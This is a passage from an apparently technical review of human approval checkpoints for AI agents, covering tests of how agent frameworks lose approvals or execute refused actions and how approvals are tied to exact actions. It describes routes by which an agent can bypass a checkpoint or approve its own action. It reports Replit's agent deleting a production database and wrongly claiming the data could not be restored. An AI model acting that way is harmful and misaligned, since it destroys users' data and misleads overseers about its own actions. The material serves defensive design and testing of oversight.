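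The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for the cooking game and 7% for image editing. It also depended on where the error was. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle about 2% less, and those with a late error 4.5% more. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the scheduled checks, while seven preferred the check at the end.

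Each of these paired trials contained an error. By the researchers' accuracy figures, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than 13.54%. The participants' preference may also partly reflect how often they saw the agent fail, since only one of each participant's seven trials was error-free.

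The test didn't include a group that checked every step. The case against checking every step comes from simulations in which Zhou and colleagues placed varying numbers of checks at random. Redoing work took up most of the time when there were very few checks, and confirming took up most of it when there were very many. The model's schedule was slightly better than the best random schedule in all three tasks.

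The model also assumes that a check always reveals any error. In the eight-person study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Sometimes it was unclear what counted as an error, for example when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the cooking game, some participants saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the step where it started.

This kind of schedule suits work the agent can redo, such as preparing the shop's 40 refunds after the warehouse flood. It doesn't suit paying them, because the model represents a mistake as lost time, and the shop may never get the money back. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

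A person with several agents must divide her attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this for clarifying questions, with separate costs for interrupting the person, for her time answering and for each task's delay. It shows that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone can always pick the right question to answer first. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. In synthetic tests, the paper's method reduced costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The method assumes every answer is correct, which is a safer assumption for a question about a delivery date than for an approval.

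### What the models agree on and what they need

Turan's and Zhou's models both imply that asking at every step is rarely best, but for different reasons. In Turan's model, extra requests tire the reviewer, who then lets more dangerous actions through. In Zhou's, they only take time, and the tenth check is as reliable as the first. Turan's formula still favours sending every request if the reviewer's capacity exceeds the number of requests, and Zhou's schedule puts a check after nearly every step if the agent is unreliable enough. But an unreliable agent would then produce the stream of requests that the reviewer in Turan's model handles worst, and neither model accounts for both effects.

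Their inputs about the agent, such as its error rate and how long a step takes, can come from logs. The inputs about the reviewer are harder to get:

| What the model needs to know about the reviewer | Model | Measured in real people? |
|---|---|---|
| How often she catches a bad request | Expected-loss rule | Yes, in experiments such as Yan's, though not for refunds |
| How many requests she can handle before her reliability falls, how fast it falls and how far | Turan's fatigue model | Not for agent approvals; mammogram readers showed no fall in detection over 200 cases |
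| How long she takes to confirm work and inspect a step | Zhou's schedule | Yes, in a ten-person pilot and the main study, with a simulated agent |
| Whether a check reveals an error | Zhou's schedule, which assumes it always does | Partly; participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials |

Short experiments can't supply the missing fatigue curve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, 80 volunteers made 12 approval decisions each, too few to test a curve that stays flat until the 25th request. A study of fatigue would need much longer sessions, with bad requests planted early and late, so researchers could compare how many each person catches at each point.

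## Tests of whether the software obeys the answer

The models in the previous section rest on the assumption that the software obeys the supervisor's answer, paying approved refunds and withholding refused ones. Software can fail to do either, so tests need to cover both. A program that never pays any refunds would pass a test that only checked refusals.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested both answers with three language models, several agent frameworks and a set of public workflows.

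### Two obligations

The researchers require two things of an agent. Refusal safety means that a refused action never takes effect after the decision, even briefly. If the shop pays a refused refund and takes the money back an hour later, it has still broken this rule. Bounded authorization completeness means that every approved action finishes within a fixed number of steps, as long as the action is still approved and possible and any conditions on the approval still hold.

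To test both, the researchers start from one saved state of the business and run it twice, once with Approve and once with Reject. For the refund, such a test might look like this:

```
def payments_after(answer):
    shop = copy_of(saved_shop)          # same orders, same balances
    run  = start_refund(shop, order="7731", amount=480)
    resume(run, answer)
    return shop.payments(order="7731")

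assert payments_after("approve") == [480]
assert payments_after("refuse")  == []
```

The test checks the shop's payment records instead of the agent's closing message, because the agent could report a refund that never happened. When an approved action was missing, Deng and colleagues ran that action on a separate copy of the state to confirm that it had been possible.

Two trivial programs were also scored on 100 cases, and each got a perfect score on one obligation and zero on the other. The program that refused everything prevented all 100 refused actions but completed none of the approved ones. The program that executed everything completed all 100 approved actions but also carried out all 100 refused ones.

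### What the models did with an answer

A language model can lose an approval before any framework is involved, by never requesting the approved action. To test this, Deng and colleagues used the shop tools from τ-bench, a public test environment for customer-service agents. They wrote 100 situations in which a customer approves or refuses something, such as a cancellation or a change of address, and ran each situation both ways with three models:

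| Model | Approvals completed | Refused actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

No code blocked refused calls in this test, so the zeros show that the models themselves respected the refusals. They also respected them in 72 further runs with added pressure, such as an urgent shipment or an earlier, broader consent left in the conversation. These results don't justify removing the checkpoint, because with 100 cases per model, the true rate of ignored refusals could be as high as 3.7%, and nobody in these cases was trying to trick the model.

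The seven unfinished approvals had several causes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. In another, the customer approved two cancellations, but the model made only the first and then asked again about the second. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange when other conversation came between the approval and the action.

Not all seven are clear mistakes. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol told the customer about a price difference and asked for confirmation before making the exchange. The researchers count this case as unfinished but separate it from plain omissions, because a newly disclosed price can justify asking again.

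They then repeated the approvals many times with five versions of the prompt, and the models completed 3,232 of 3,300 runs (97.9%). When the prompt included a running list of what the customer had approved and what was already done, all three models completed every one of their 150 runs. Such a list may be a useful precaution, but the comparison covered only 30 tasks, and the differences from the original prompt were small enough to be due to chance. Restating exactly what the customer had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completed runs from 142 to all 150 on the same tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the restatement helped on two tasks and hurt on three.

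### Approvals that the frameworks lost

For the framework tests, Deng and colleagues reused saved tool calls, so a missing action could no longer be the model's omission.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require confirmation for a tool by setting `require_confirmation` to `True`, according to *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*. The researchers used three tasks in which the agent asks to cancel two orders, and they approved both. ADK 2.14.0 made both cancellations when they answered one request at a time or sent two separate replies in parallel, but only one when they put both approvals in a single reply.

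The loss occurred in all three tasks with each of the three models. The model had little to do with it, so the nine losses are repeated instances of one fault. Both approvals were in the record, so a log of decisions would have looked complete. A shop whose approval page has an "approve all" button could hit this fault every day. Until Google fixes it, the page could send each approval separately, which worked in the test.

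CrewAI, another agent framework, failed to act on approvals when it restored a paused run. Suppose the payment step is a join, a step that waits for several branches. It needs both the supervisor's approval and a damage report from the courier. The report arrives on Monday evening, and the run pauses until the supervisor approves on Tuesday. In the test, CrewAI 1.15.37 recorded approvals like hers and kept the earlier results available, but the restored run no longer treated the approved step as pending, so the customer's refund would never go out.

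CrewAI lost 336 of 672 approvals this way. The researchers repaired a copy of its source code to restore the join's bookkeeping and handle the remaining branches and routers, and that copy completed all 672. They made these changes together, so the test doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough.

CrewAI also stopped all 672 refused actions. But under the conditions in which it dropped approved work, nothing would have run whatever the reviewer answered, so the actions it stopped there are not evidence that it obeys a refusal. Only comparing these results with the Approve results reveals this.

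Several controls passed. The researchers ran saved calls through LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK under three runtime conditions, with both decisions. GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each completed 36 of 36 runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 18 of 18 in each framework. Mastra, a framework that pauses inside a step, also passed a smaller test with email, to-do and payment tasks. The faults in ADK and CrewAI are therefore avoidable, though other researchers found different problems, described below, in LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK.

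### Approvals that outlived their reasons

An approval can also take effect when it no longer should. Deng and colleagues tested this with banking tools in Agno 3.1.12, another agent framework.

In one test, a customer approved a transfer on condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Before the run resumed, another authorized payment left too little money to cover both the transfer and the reserve. Agno still made the transfer in all four such runs with each model. In another test, the customer approved a transfer, then used the message that resumed the run to withdraw that approval and approve a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before the model processed the new message in all four runs with each model.

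The identical results across three models suggest that the cause lies in how Agno resumes. Agno attaches its confirmation to a tool call, and a sentence in the conversation doesn't cancel it. The same tests also counted newly approved transfers that never happened, but these ranged from none with Claude Haiku 5.5 to eight with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Those counts are hard to compare because the researchers had to adapt the procedure for those two models.

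Similarly, a supervisor at the shop might approve the $480 refund "if the customer hasn't already had a replacement". If a colleague then sends a replacement overnight, a program that stored only her approval, without the condition, will still pay the refund.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) sent two answers to the same saved pause in LangGraph 1.2.9, first `True` and then `False`. LangGraph stored the second answer but returned the result of the first. It reuses the recorded answer so that a repeated answer is harmless, which is a sensible design choice. But someone who returns to a saved approval and changes their answer still gets the result of the original one.

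A repeated answer was harmless only when it came after the first had finished. When several processes resumed one pause at once, each could run the protected action. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every competing process ran it, and in the other four, at least 93% did. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten attempts. A supervisor who double-clicks "approve" could trigger this if two of the shop's web servers each handle one click. The single database operation recommended earlier for late answers would let only one of the clicks through.

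### Refused actions that still ran

Building a checkpoint into a workflow doesn't ensure that anything depends on the answer. Deng and colleagues looked for this fault in n8n, a visual workflow builder. From an archive of 5,606 public workflows, they selected 100 whose approval paths they could interpret, and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Workflows left |
|---|---|
| Selected for testing | 100 |
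| Both the Approve and the Reject run reached an end | 67 |
| The action ran after Approve, as it should | 65 |
| The two runs were comparable under the workflow's policy | 59 |
| The protected action also ran after Reject | 4 |

The tests ran the original boxes and connections in n8n 2.43.5 and intercepted requests to outside services, so no real message went out. Four of the 59 workflows is 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The 59 weren't a random sample, so that interval doesn't apply to public n8n workflows in general.

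Three of the four workflows waited for an answer and then never read it. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. In code, the mistake looks like this:

```
answer = wait_for_supervisor(refund)
issue_refund(refund)                  # runs after either answer
```

The fourth workflow read the answer and took the correct branch, but the branch for refusals wrote the wrong status:

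```
if answer == "approve":
    save(order, refund_status="Approved")
else:
    save(order, refund_status="Approved")    # wrong value
```

The workflow's refusal branch marked the order "Approved", so if another program pays every order with that status, the refused refund goes out. Changing the status to "Pending" fixed this. All four workflows passed a check that tested only whether an approval step was present, so a reviewer who glanced at the diagram might have passed them too.

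CrewAI's documentation shows how easily a developer could make the first mistake. In its basic form, CrewAI's feedback feature collects the person's comment and passes it to the next step. That step has to check the comment and stop if the person said no. If the developer lists possible outcomes instead, a language model picks one based on the free-text comment. The outcome of a comment such as "fine, but check the photo first" then depends on the model's interpretation, so fixed buttons would be a safer way to approve a payment.

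Refused actions can also run when an agent reaches its tools by an unusual route. In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested LangChain's two review modes, one for batches of tool calls and one for individual calls, in Deep Agents, LangChain's library of ready-made agents. The batched mode records a refusal only as a message in the conversation, and a separate piece of code, the router, reads that message and blocks the call. But LangChain also lets middleware skip the router by jumping directly to the step that runs tools.

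Batched review worked on the normal route but failed in four of six tests on the direct route. In three of those failures, the call ran before anyone had seen a request, and in the fourth it ran after the reviewer had refused it. The mode that pauses separately for each call worked in all nine of its tests, including six on the direct route, because it applies the reviewer's answer at the point where the tool runs. The separate mode is therefore the safer choice for developers who use middleware that jumps to the tools.

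The OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph passed the paired tests, but *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) shows that their pauses don't hold back actions that need no approval, as a developer might expect them to. Suppose that in one turn the model requests the $480 refund, which needs approval, and an email saying that the money is on its way, which doesn't. In LangGraph 1.2.7 and version 0.17.7 of OpenAI's SDK, the refund waits but the email goes out during the pause, so the customer has it even if the supervisor then refuses the refund. Khan found the same behavior in LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's Agent Framework and the JavaScript edition of LangGraph.

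Khan calls this a violation because operators expect a pause to stop the whole run. A developer could reasonably reply that the email had no checkpoint and so the software did what its settings told it to do. In either case it helps to know exactly what the pause holds back. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step, and recorded which actions ran during the pause:

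| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same step as the approval, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
| In a later step, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

So the shop can keep the email back by placing it after the approval.

### How far these results reach

None of these tests estimates how common the faults are. Deng and colleagues say they chose risky situations on purpose and their figures don't measure how often deployed systems fail. Their large counts also come from few underlying cases. CrewAI's 672 approvals started from 42 saved proposals, covering 37 distinct actions and 20 customers, which the researchers ran under a fixed set of conditions. A loss of "half" therefore applies only to those conditions. Another CrewAI workflow might lose none of its approvals or all of them, depending on whether it relies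 on the affected kind of join or router.

Some of the classification involved judgment. The researchers had the three models label cases, and the labels for what the workflows meant agreed only weakly (kappa 0.19 to 0.48). This matters less because the main results come from recorded actions. Another team could confirm the ADK and CrewAI faults in an afternoon with the same versions, but no one has yet published a replication. Xia's team and Khan provide independent evidence that software can mishandle a person's answer, though they tested different faults.

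The results apply to particular versions, and it's unclear which faults remain. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a March fix that keeps a model's settings when a run resumes after human feedback. In June, CrewAI also repaired router-loop steps that wait for any of several sources. Version 1.15.37 came after both fixes and still lost approvals. Agno's *HITL confirmations propagate to tool execution on deserialization* (2026) describes an August repair, in version 2.8.7, that keeps a confirmation attached to the right tool after a save and reload, but the stale transfers happened in a later version, 3.1.12.

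As far as is known, the maintainers of ADK, CrewAI and Agno have not released a fix or replied publicly. Users had already reported two of the other faults. Xia and colleagues cite a LangChain issue from September 2026 about the direct route to the tools. An older LangGraph issue describes the ignored second answer, which Khan reproduced in five releases from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

### Six tests for a developer

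A developer can check for most of these faults with a fake payment service that records every request it receives. The expected result of each test below is what that record should contain.

| Test | What to do | Expected result | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve the $480 refund after a parallel branch has finished | One payment of $480 | CrewAI's lost approvals |
| Reject | Refuse the same refund from the same starting state | No payment, and no order marked "Approved" | The four n8n workflows |
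| Approve one of two | Request two refunds at once. Approve both in one reply, then start again and approve only the first | Two payments, then only the first | ADK's combined replies; answers matched to the wrong request |
| Change the facts | Approve, then send a replacement before the run resumes | No payment until someone decides again | Agno's broken reserve condition |
| Withdraw | Approve, then withdraw the approval before the run resumes | No payment | Agno's withdrawn transfer |
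| Restart | Stop the program during the pause, restart it and send the approval from two processes at once | One payment | Lost saved state; LangGraph's duplicate actions |

The Approve test should come first, because software that never sends refunds would also pass the Reject test. The Restart test needs a second version in which the program crashes just after the payment service accepts the refund, since Khan found that LangGraph and CrewAI can repeat finished work after a crash or restore. The payment record should still show only one refund, which requires the idempotency key described earlier.

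The Withdraw test also has a harder version, in which the supervisor changes her mind after the tool has started. Khan cancelled runs while a slow tool was working in a separate thread. In all five Python frameworks tested, the tool's action took effect after the software had reported the cancellation. The program should therefore check with the payment service before it shows the supervisor a "cancelled" message that implies no money has moved.

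These tests work best with a scripted model that always requests the same refund, because any missing payment must then be caused by the software. Most of the framework faults appeared every time under the same conditions, so a few runs should reveal them. Omissions by a real model are rarer and take many more runs to detect. If a model omits 2% of approved actions, ten runs would show no omissions 82% of the time, and about 150 runs would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing one.

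The tests should also run again after upgrades and settings changes. Xia and colleagues tested DeepSeek Harness, a program for running agents with plugins, with one plugin that enforced a policy and another that asked a person for approval. The policy plugin initially ran first, but switching it from "observe" to "enforce" registered it again behind the approval plugin. The approval plugin's answer ended the process, so when the operator approved an edit that the policy prohibited, the edit went ahead without a policy check. Turning the approval plugin off and on restored the check, and the next mode switch removed it again. Both plugins were active throughout, with the same final settings, so the settings page would not have revealed the fault.

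## Tying an approval to the action that runs

When the supervisor clicks "approve", the program stores her answer. Later, perhaps in another process, it sends a request to the payment service. If the code only checks that an approval exists, several things can go wrong in between:

- The arguments change. She approved $480 to the customer's card, but the request contains a different card.
- The facts change. A colleague sends a replacement overnight, much as another payment used up the reserve in the transfers that Deng and colleagues tested.
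- The policy changes. The shop lowers its refund limit while the request waits.
- Another path reaches the same action, such as a nightly script that calls the refund function.
- The agent holds the payment service's key, so it can send the request itself and skip the checkpoint.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for such faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all the faults. In five of the advisories, something changed after the approval. For example, if a script changed after a user approved `sh ./script.sh`, OpenClaw would run the new contents. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product ran something the approval didn't cover. Claude Code let users approve a plugin at one fixed version but could install the latest code from a branch with the same name. Cursor's installation window showed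 a command but hid its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro picked cases that fit a definition, so the collection can't show how common these faults are.

A request's text can misdescribe the action, so the program should build it from the recorded call.

### Approving a digest

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data. If one digit of the refund changes, the digest changes completely. UT Austin's *Authorization you build* uses digests to tie an approval to one exact action. Adapted to the refund, the method looks like this:

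```
# When the model requests the refund
intent = {
    "call":  {"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "7731",
              "amount": 480, "card": "card_52"},
    "facts": {"refunded_so_far": 0, "replacement_sent": False},
    "refund_id": "r-2209"}

# When the supervisor answers
approvals.save(
    choice     = "approve",
    digest     = sha256(canonical(intent)),
    approver   = signed_in_user,
    expires_at = now() + minutes(15),
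    nonce      = random_id())

# Just before the payment
def pay(intent, approval_id):
    a = approvals.load(approval_id)
    require(a.choice == "approve")
    require(a.digest == sha256(canonical(intent)))
    require(now() < a.expires_at)
    require(look_up_facts("7731") == intent["facts"])
    require(mark_used_once(a.nonce, intent["refund_id"]))
    result = payments.refund(intent["call"],
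                             idempotency_key=intent["refund_id"])
    save_receipt(intent, a, result)
```

If the agent changes the amount to $840 after the approval, the digests differ and the program stops. The function `canonical` always writes the same data the same way, because otherwise merely reordering the fields would also change the digest.

The digest stays the same even if a colleague has sent a replacement, because `intent` still contains Monday's facts, so the program looks the facts up again. The 15-minute limit, which comes from UT Austin, starts when the supervisor answers, so it doesn't affect a request that waited all weekend. A refund that she approves in the afternoon for payment at night would need a longer limit.

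The nonce is a random identifier that the program accepts once, so a second click on "approve" doesn't cause a second payment. But if the program crashes after marking the nonce as used and before paying, a simple retry fails and the customer never gets the refund. `mark_used_once` should therefore let the same `refund_id` through again, and the idempotency key then keeps the payment service from paying twice.

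The agent must not be able to write to the table of approvals, or it could compute a digest and approve its own refund. *SecureClaw* (2026) prevents this by making the digest depend on a secret key that only the checking components hold. The component that carries out the action recomputes the digest first.

A short gap remains between looking up the facts and paying. A program can close it for facts in its own database by checking them and recording the payment in one transaction. Closing it is harder when the facts are in other systems. Lyu, Ren and colleagues point out in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) that a check on the order's version number can't detect a new refund policy, because changing the policy doesn't change the order. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval system issues a single-use permit for the exact action, and the other system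 uses up the permit in the same step as the change. But a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the supervisor withdraws her approval, so it should last seconds rather than hours.

The receipt should contain the payment service's own record of what happened, since the agent's account may be wrong. In 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database and said that nobody could restore the data, but the restore worked, according to UT Austin. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that compares the changes an action made with the approved ones before later steps may continue. In a test on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. For the refund, it could stop the next step if the receipt showed $480 and an unapproved voucher, although a payment already sent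 may be hard to recover.

### Which changes should cancel an approval

The code above asks again whenever any listed fact differs. That is safe but crude. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. Five things could change before it pays:

| Change | Does the reason for the refund still hold? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name | Yes | Updates the name and continues |
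| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continues |
| The item turns out not to be defective | No | Reconsiders the task |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Blocks the refund |
| Someone else pays the refund | No | Blocks the refund |

The program stores conditions, such as "the amount is within the limit", rather than only the old values. When something changes, it tests the conditions that the change could affect. Lyu and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that starts again after any change. Both stopped every invalid action, but the simpler rule also discarded all 84,000 actions that were still valid.

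The 210,000 test runs are less impressive than they look because they repeat 15 cases, and the researchers used the same business rules to make the decisions and to define the right answers. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but not whether a developer would think of every condition. The program never checks a condition the developer forgot, so if nobody lists "no replacement sent", it will issue the refund even if the customer already got a replacement.

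*Right to History* (2026) handles policy changes by sending an approved action through the whole policy check again. A marker keeps the second pass from asking the person again, but the pass rechecks everything else, including whether the agent still has permission to act.

Popular frameworks don't automatically tie an approval to the action that runs. Santos-Grueiro ran LangChain's approval middleware with five language models and changed the approval or the data after each model had requested an action. LangChain made all 28 resulting writes without valid approval. In matched runs with a check at the moment of writing, the system refused all 28. Telling the model about the change also helps. In separate tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 25 of 36 runs with an unauthorized action when it wasn't told of the change, and one of 36 when it was. But in the LangChain runs, the model had no turn between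 the change and the action, so it couldn't have acted on a notice.

The program must also check that a single approval is both still in force and matches the current order. Suppose one supervisor approves a refund on order 7731, and the order then changes. A second supervisor approves the refund on the new version, then withdraws that approval. If the program checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current order, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers the current refund.

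### Guarded commits

The digest code works only if every refund passes through `pay`. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that enforces this. A separate component, the adapter, holds the payment key instead of the agent, so the agent has to ask the adapter to pay. The adapter then looks for a matching approval in an append-only ledger, where programs can add records but can't alter old ones.

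At the start of a run, another component, the transaction manager, notes which version of the shop's policy applies and how far the ledger extends. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this pinning. The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

1. **Path coverage.** The run followed a permitted path, and the right kind of reviewer answered on that path.
2. **Pinned policy and ledger.** The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger position that the manager noted.
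3. **Identical artifact.** The refund about to run has the same digest as the approved one.
4. **Valid reuse.** If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, that source passes its own tests.

In the simplest case, the supervisor approves the $480 refund. The ledger stores her decision and identity with digests of the refund and of the evidence she saw, such as the customer's message and the order record. The adapter finds this approval record, checks it and pays the refund. If the payment service doesn't respond, the adapter tries again with an idempotency key derived from the approval record.

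If the reviewer cuts the refund from $480 to $240, the program applies her change to the original refund and confirms that the result is $240. It then stores digests of the original refund, her change and the result in the ledger. If the agent later asks the adapter for a $480 refund, perhaps because the old amount is still in the conversation, the request's digest doesn't match the approved one and the adapter rejects it.

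An earlier decision can cover a new run. Suppose a run crashes after the approver accepts a refund but before the adapter pays it, and the shop starts again from the beginning. If the evidence and policy are the same and the approver's authority is still valid, the program may reuse the decision, but it must write a new ledger record that points to the original. The evidence must include the amount already refunded. Otherwise, a second refund on the order would look identical to the first, and the old approval could release it.

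The design doesn't account for facts that change during the wait. None of the four conditions requires the adapter to look up the order again just before paying, so a replacement sent overnight wouldn't stop an approved refund. The adapter also applies the policy pinned at the start of the run, even if the shop has since tightened it. Pinning the policy makes it easier to reconstruct why a payment went out, but for refunds it would be sensible to check the current facts and the current limit too.

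#### The evidence

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested path coverage on 999 artificial workflow plans. They left some intact and damaged others by removing an approval step, using the wrong kind of step, or covering only some of the paths. The validator accepted every intact plan and rejected every damaged one. This is a useful test of the algorithm, but the researchers generated both the plans and the faults, and no attacker tried to bypass the adapter.

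They also converted 271,035 public records of human decisions into the ledger's format. Some concern code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, others machine translations for Wikipedia, and a small set concerns suggestions to writers. Where a record included the reviewed item, recomputing its digest always gave the same result. They then went through the records in order and asked how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing earlier decisions, with or without extra automatic rules:

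| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Records that included the reviewed item | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Reviews skipped by reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Decisions that would have differed from the human one | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Decisions that would have differed from the human one | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

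The percentages of differing decisions look low because they are calculated over all records. Among the writing suggestions that skipped review, about 38% would have had a different outcome if reviewed. One likely reason is that the program compared the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion itself, and people can reasonably accept one suggestion and reject another for the same paragraph. In the refund example, this would be like reusing an approval because the customer's message is the same, even if the refund amount is different.

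For translations, an automatic rule let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed checks on terms and structure. Roughly 63% of the extra passages it let through would have had a different outcome if reviewed. A different outcome isn't always an error, since an editor may only have smoothed a sentence. One advantage of keeping a ledger is that these differences were easy to trace to the rule.

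The public records contain no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the skipped shares are upper estimates of what the full design would allow. Nobody has compared guarded commits with an approval system already in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim only that the design is feasible, not that it works better in deployment.

### Coverage of every path

A developer can check coverage before the agent runs if the workflow is a graph, with boxes for steps and arrows between them. Coverage means that every path from the start to the protected action passes through a checkpoint. Take a workflow with a special route for late deliveries:

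```
start → classify → damaged item  → supervisor → pay refund
                 → late delivery → pay refund
```

To test it, the program removes the supervisor's step and asks whether it can still reach the payment:

```
def covered(graph, checkpoints, action):
    remaining = graph.without(checkpoints)
    return not remaining.can_reach("start", action)
```

In this workflow, the action can be reached through the late deliveries without a supervisor's approval, so the workflow fails. A check that only looked for a supervisor somewhere in the graph would pass it.

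Agentproof offers both checks. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, built it to read workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. It makes six basic checks:

- The workflow's end is reachable from the start.
- Every reachable step can lead to the end.
- No step before the end is a dead end.
- Every arrow out of a branching step has a condition.
- The graph contains a human step.
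- Every tool step names its tools.

The coverage check is optional and applies to tools that the developer marks as sensitive. When a check fails, Agentproof prints a path that shows the fault. The basic checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 sample workflows. Agentproof found structural faults in five, including an email workflow that drafted replies but never sent them. Ten failed the check for a human step anywhere in the workflow, though the researchers considered some of the ten harmless. Because they deliberately put faults in some of the workflows, neither number estimates how often real workflows are faulty.

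In LangGraph, the tool identifies human steps by looking for "human" in the name, so it would overlook `supervisor_approval` and might count `human_readable_summary` as a review. It also assigns tools only to tool steps, so it could miss a refund tool that the agent can use inside its own step.

The coverage check can also reject a workflow that behaves as intended, because it ignores conditions and assumes that a run can take any arrow, whatever the amount. For example, a shop's workflow fails the check if refunds under $100 skip approval and go straight to the same payment step as larger ones. The developer can fix this by creating a separate tool for small refunds, with its own $100 cap, and marking only the tool for larger refunds as sensitive.

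### A covered path can still ignore the answer

This workflow passes the coverage check:

```
start → supervisor → pay refund
```

Every path in the workflow goes through the supervisor, but the payment step runs without checking her answer, so the shop pays even if she refuses. Three of the n8n workflows that Deng and colleagues tested had this fault.

If the graph has separate arrows for "approve" and "refuse", a developer can also remove the "approve" arrows and check that the payment is no longer reachable. This would catch the workflow above once the developer had labeled its arrow as the route for both answers. It wouldn't catch a refusal branch that writes "Approved" in the order record, because the graph doesn't show the values a branch writes. The paired Approve and Reject tests are still necessary.

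The approval must also come before the action. One of Agentproof's sample policies is meant to require approval for deployments, but it calls for an approval after each deployment. A workflow that released the software first and asked for approval afterwards would therefore satisfy it.

### The costs

The checks take little time. Santos-Grueiro's evaluator added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. Having to ask for approval again is a bigger problem. In one load test, 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, each with an approval for the record's current version. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the other 15 approvals.

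Tying each approval to a narrow set of conditions avoids much of this. In the warehouse flood, suppose the supervisor approves 40 refunds. If the program ties each approval to its own order, paying one refund leaves the other approvals valid. If it ties them all to the shop's total refunds for the day, the first payment cancels the other 39 approvals and she has to review those refunds again. Santos-Grueiro found a similar effect with counters shared across a whole service, which caused refusals in nine harmless cases. Checking only facts about the action itself let all nine through. However, any fact the developer leaves out of the check can change unnoticed.

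Keeping the credential away from the agent takes more work. UT Austin's slides show that in the Replit incident, one credential opened both the test and production databases. Coding agents are especially hard to separate from credentials because they often run commands with the user's access. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest short-lived keys that only the adapter receives, a network that blocks the agent from the payment service, or a sandbox with a single way to request a payment. The shop would also need to remove old keys from scripts and settings files. The need for this separation is obvious when a tool takes no arguments. *SecureClaw* points out that such a call contains nothing to check, so a digest won't help if the agent can reach a tool called `pay_all_pending`.

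The adapter then becomes a critical part of the shop. Anyone who controls it can make payments without approval, and no refunds go out while it is down. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their design adds little for a team whose release system already stores the evidence and checks the exact item.

Some services don't accept idempotency keys, and none of these designs fully solves that problem. After a lost connection, the adapter should search the service's records for a refund on that order before it retries. If the service has no searchable records, the program should hold any further refund on the order until a person checks the bank account.

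## Usage records and surveys of how people approve

A digest can prove that the refund the shop is about to pay is the one the supervisor approved, but not that she read the request. Vendors have records of what people clicked, and researchers have asked people how they decide. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software developers who use coding agents.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

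Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

It's tempting to conclude that users click without reading. But an approval rate depends on how many requests deserve refusal as well as on how carefully people look. Suppose the shop's supervisor gets 1,000 refund requests and should refuse 20 of them:

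| What the supervisor does | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every bad request | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| Refuses half of the bad requests | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 980 | 20 | 100% |
| Refuses 70 good requests and no bad ones | 910 | 20 | 93% |

The approval rates for perfect review and no review differ by only two percentage points. A supervisor with a 93% approval rate would look the strictest of the four, yet she could be refusing refunds to 70 honest customers and stopping no bad refunds.

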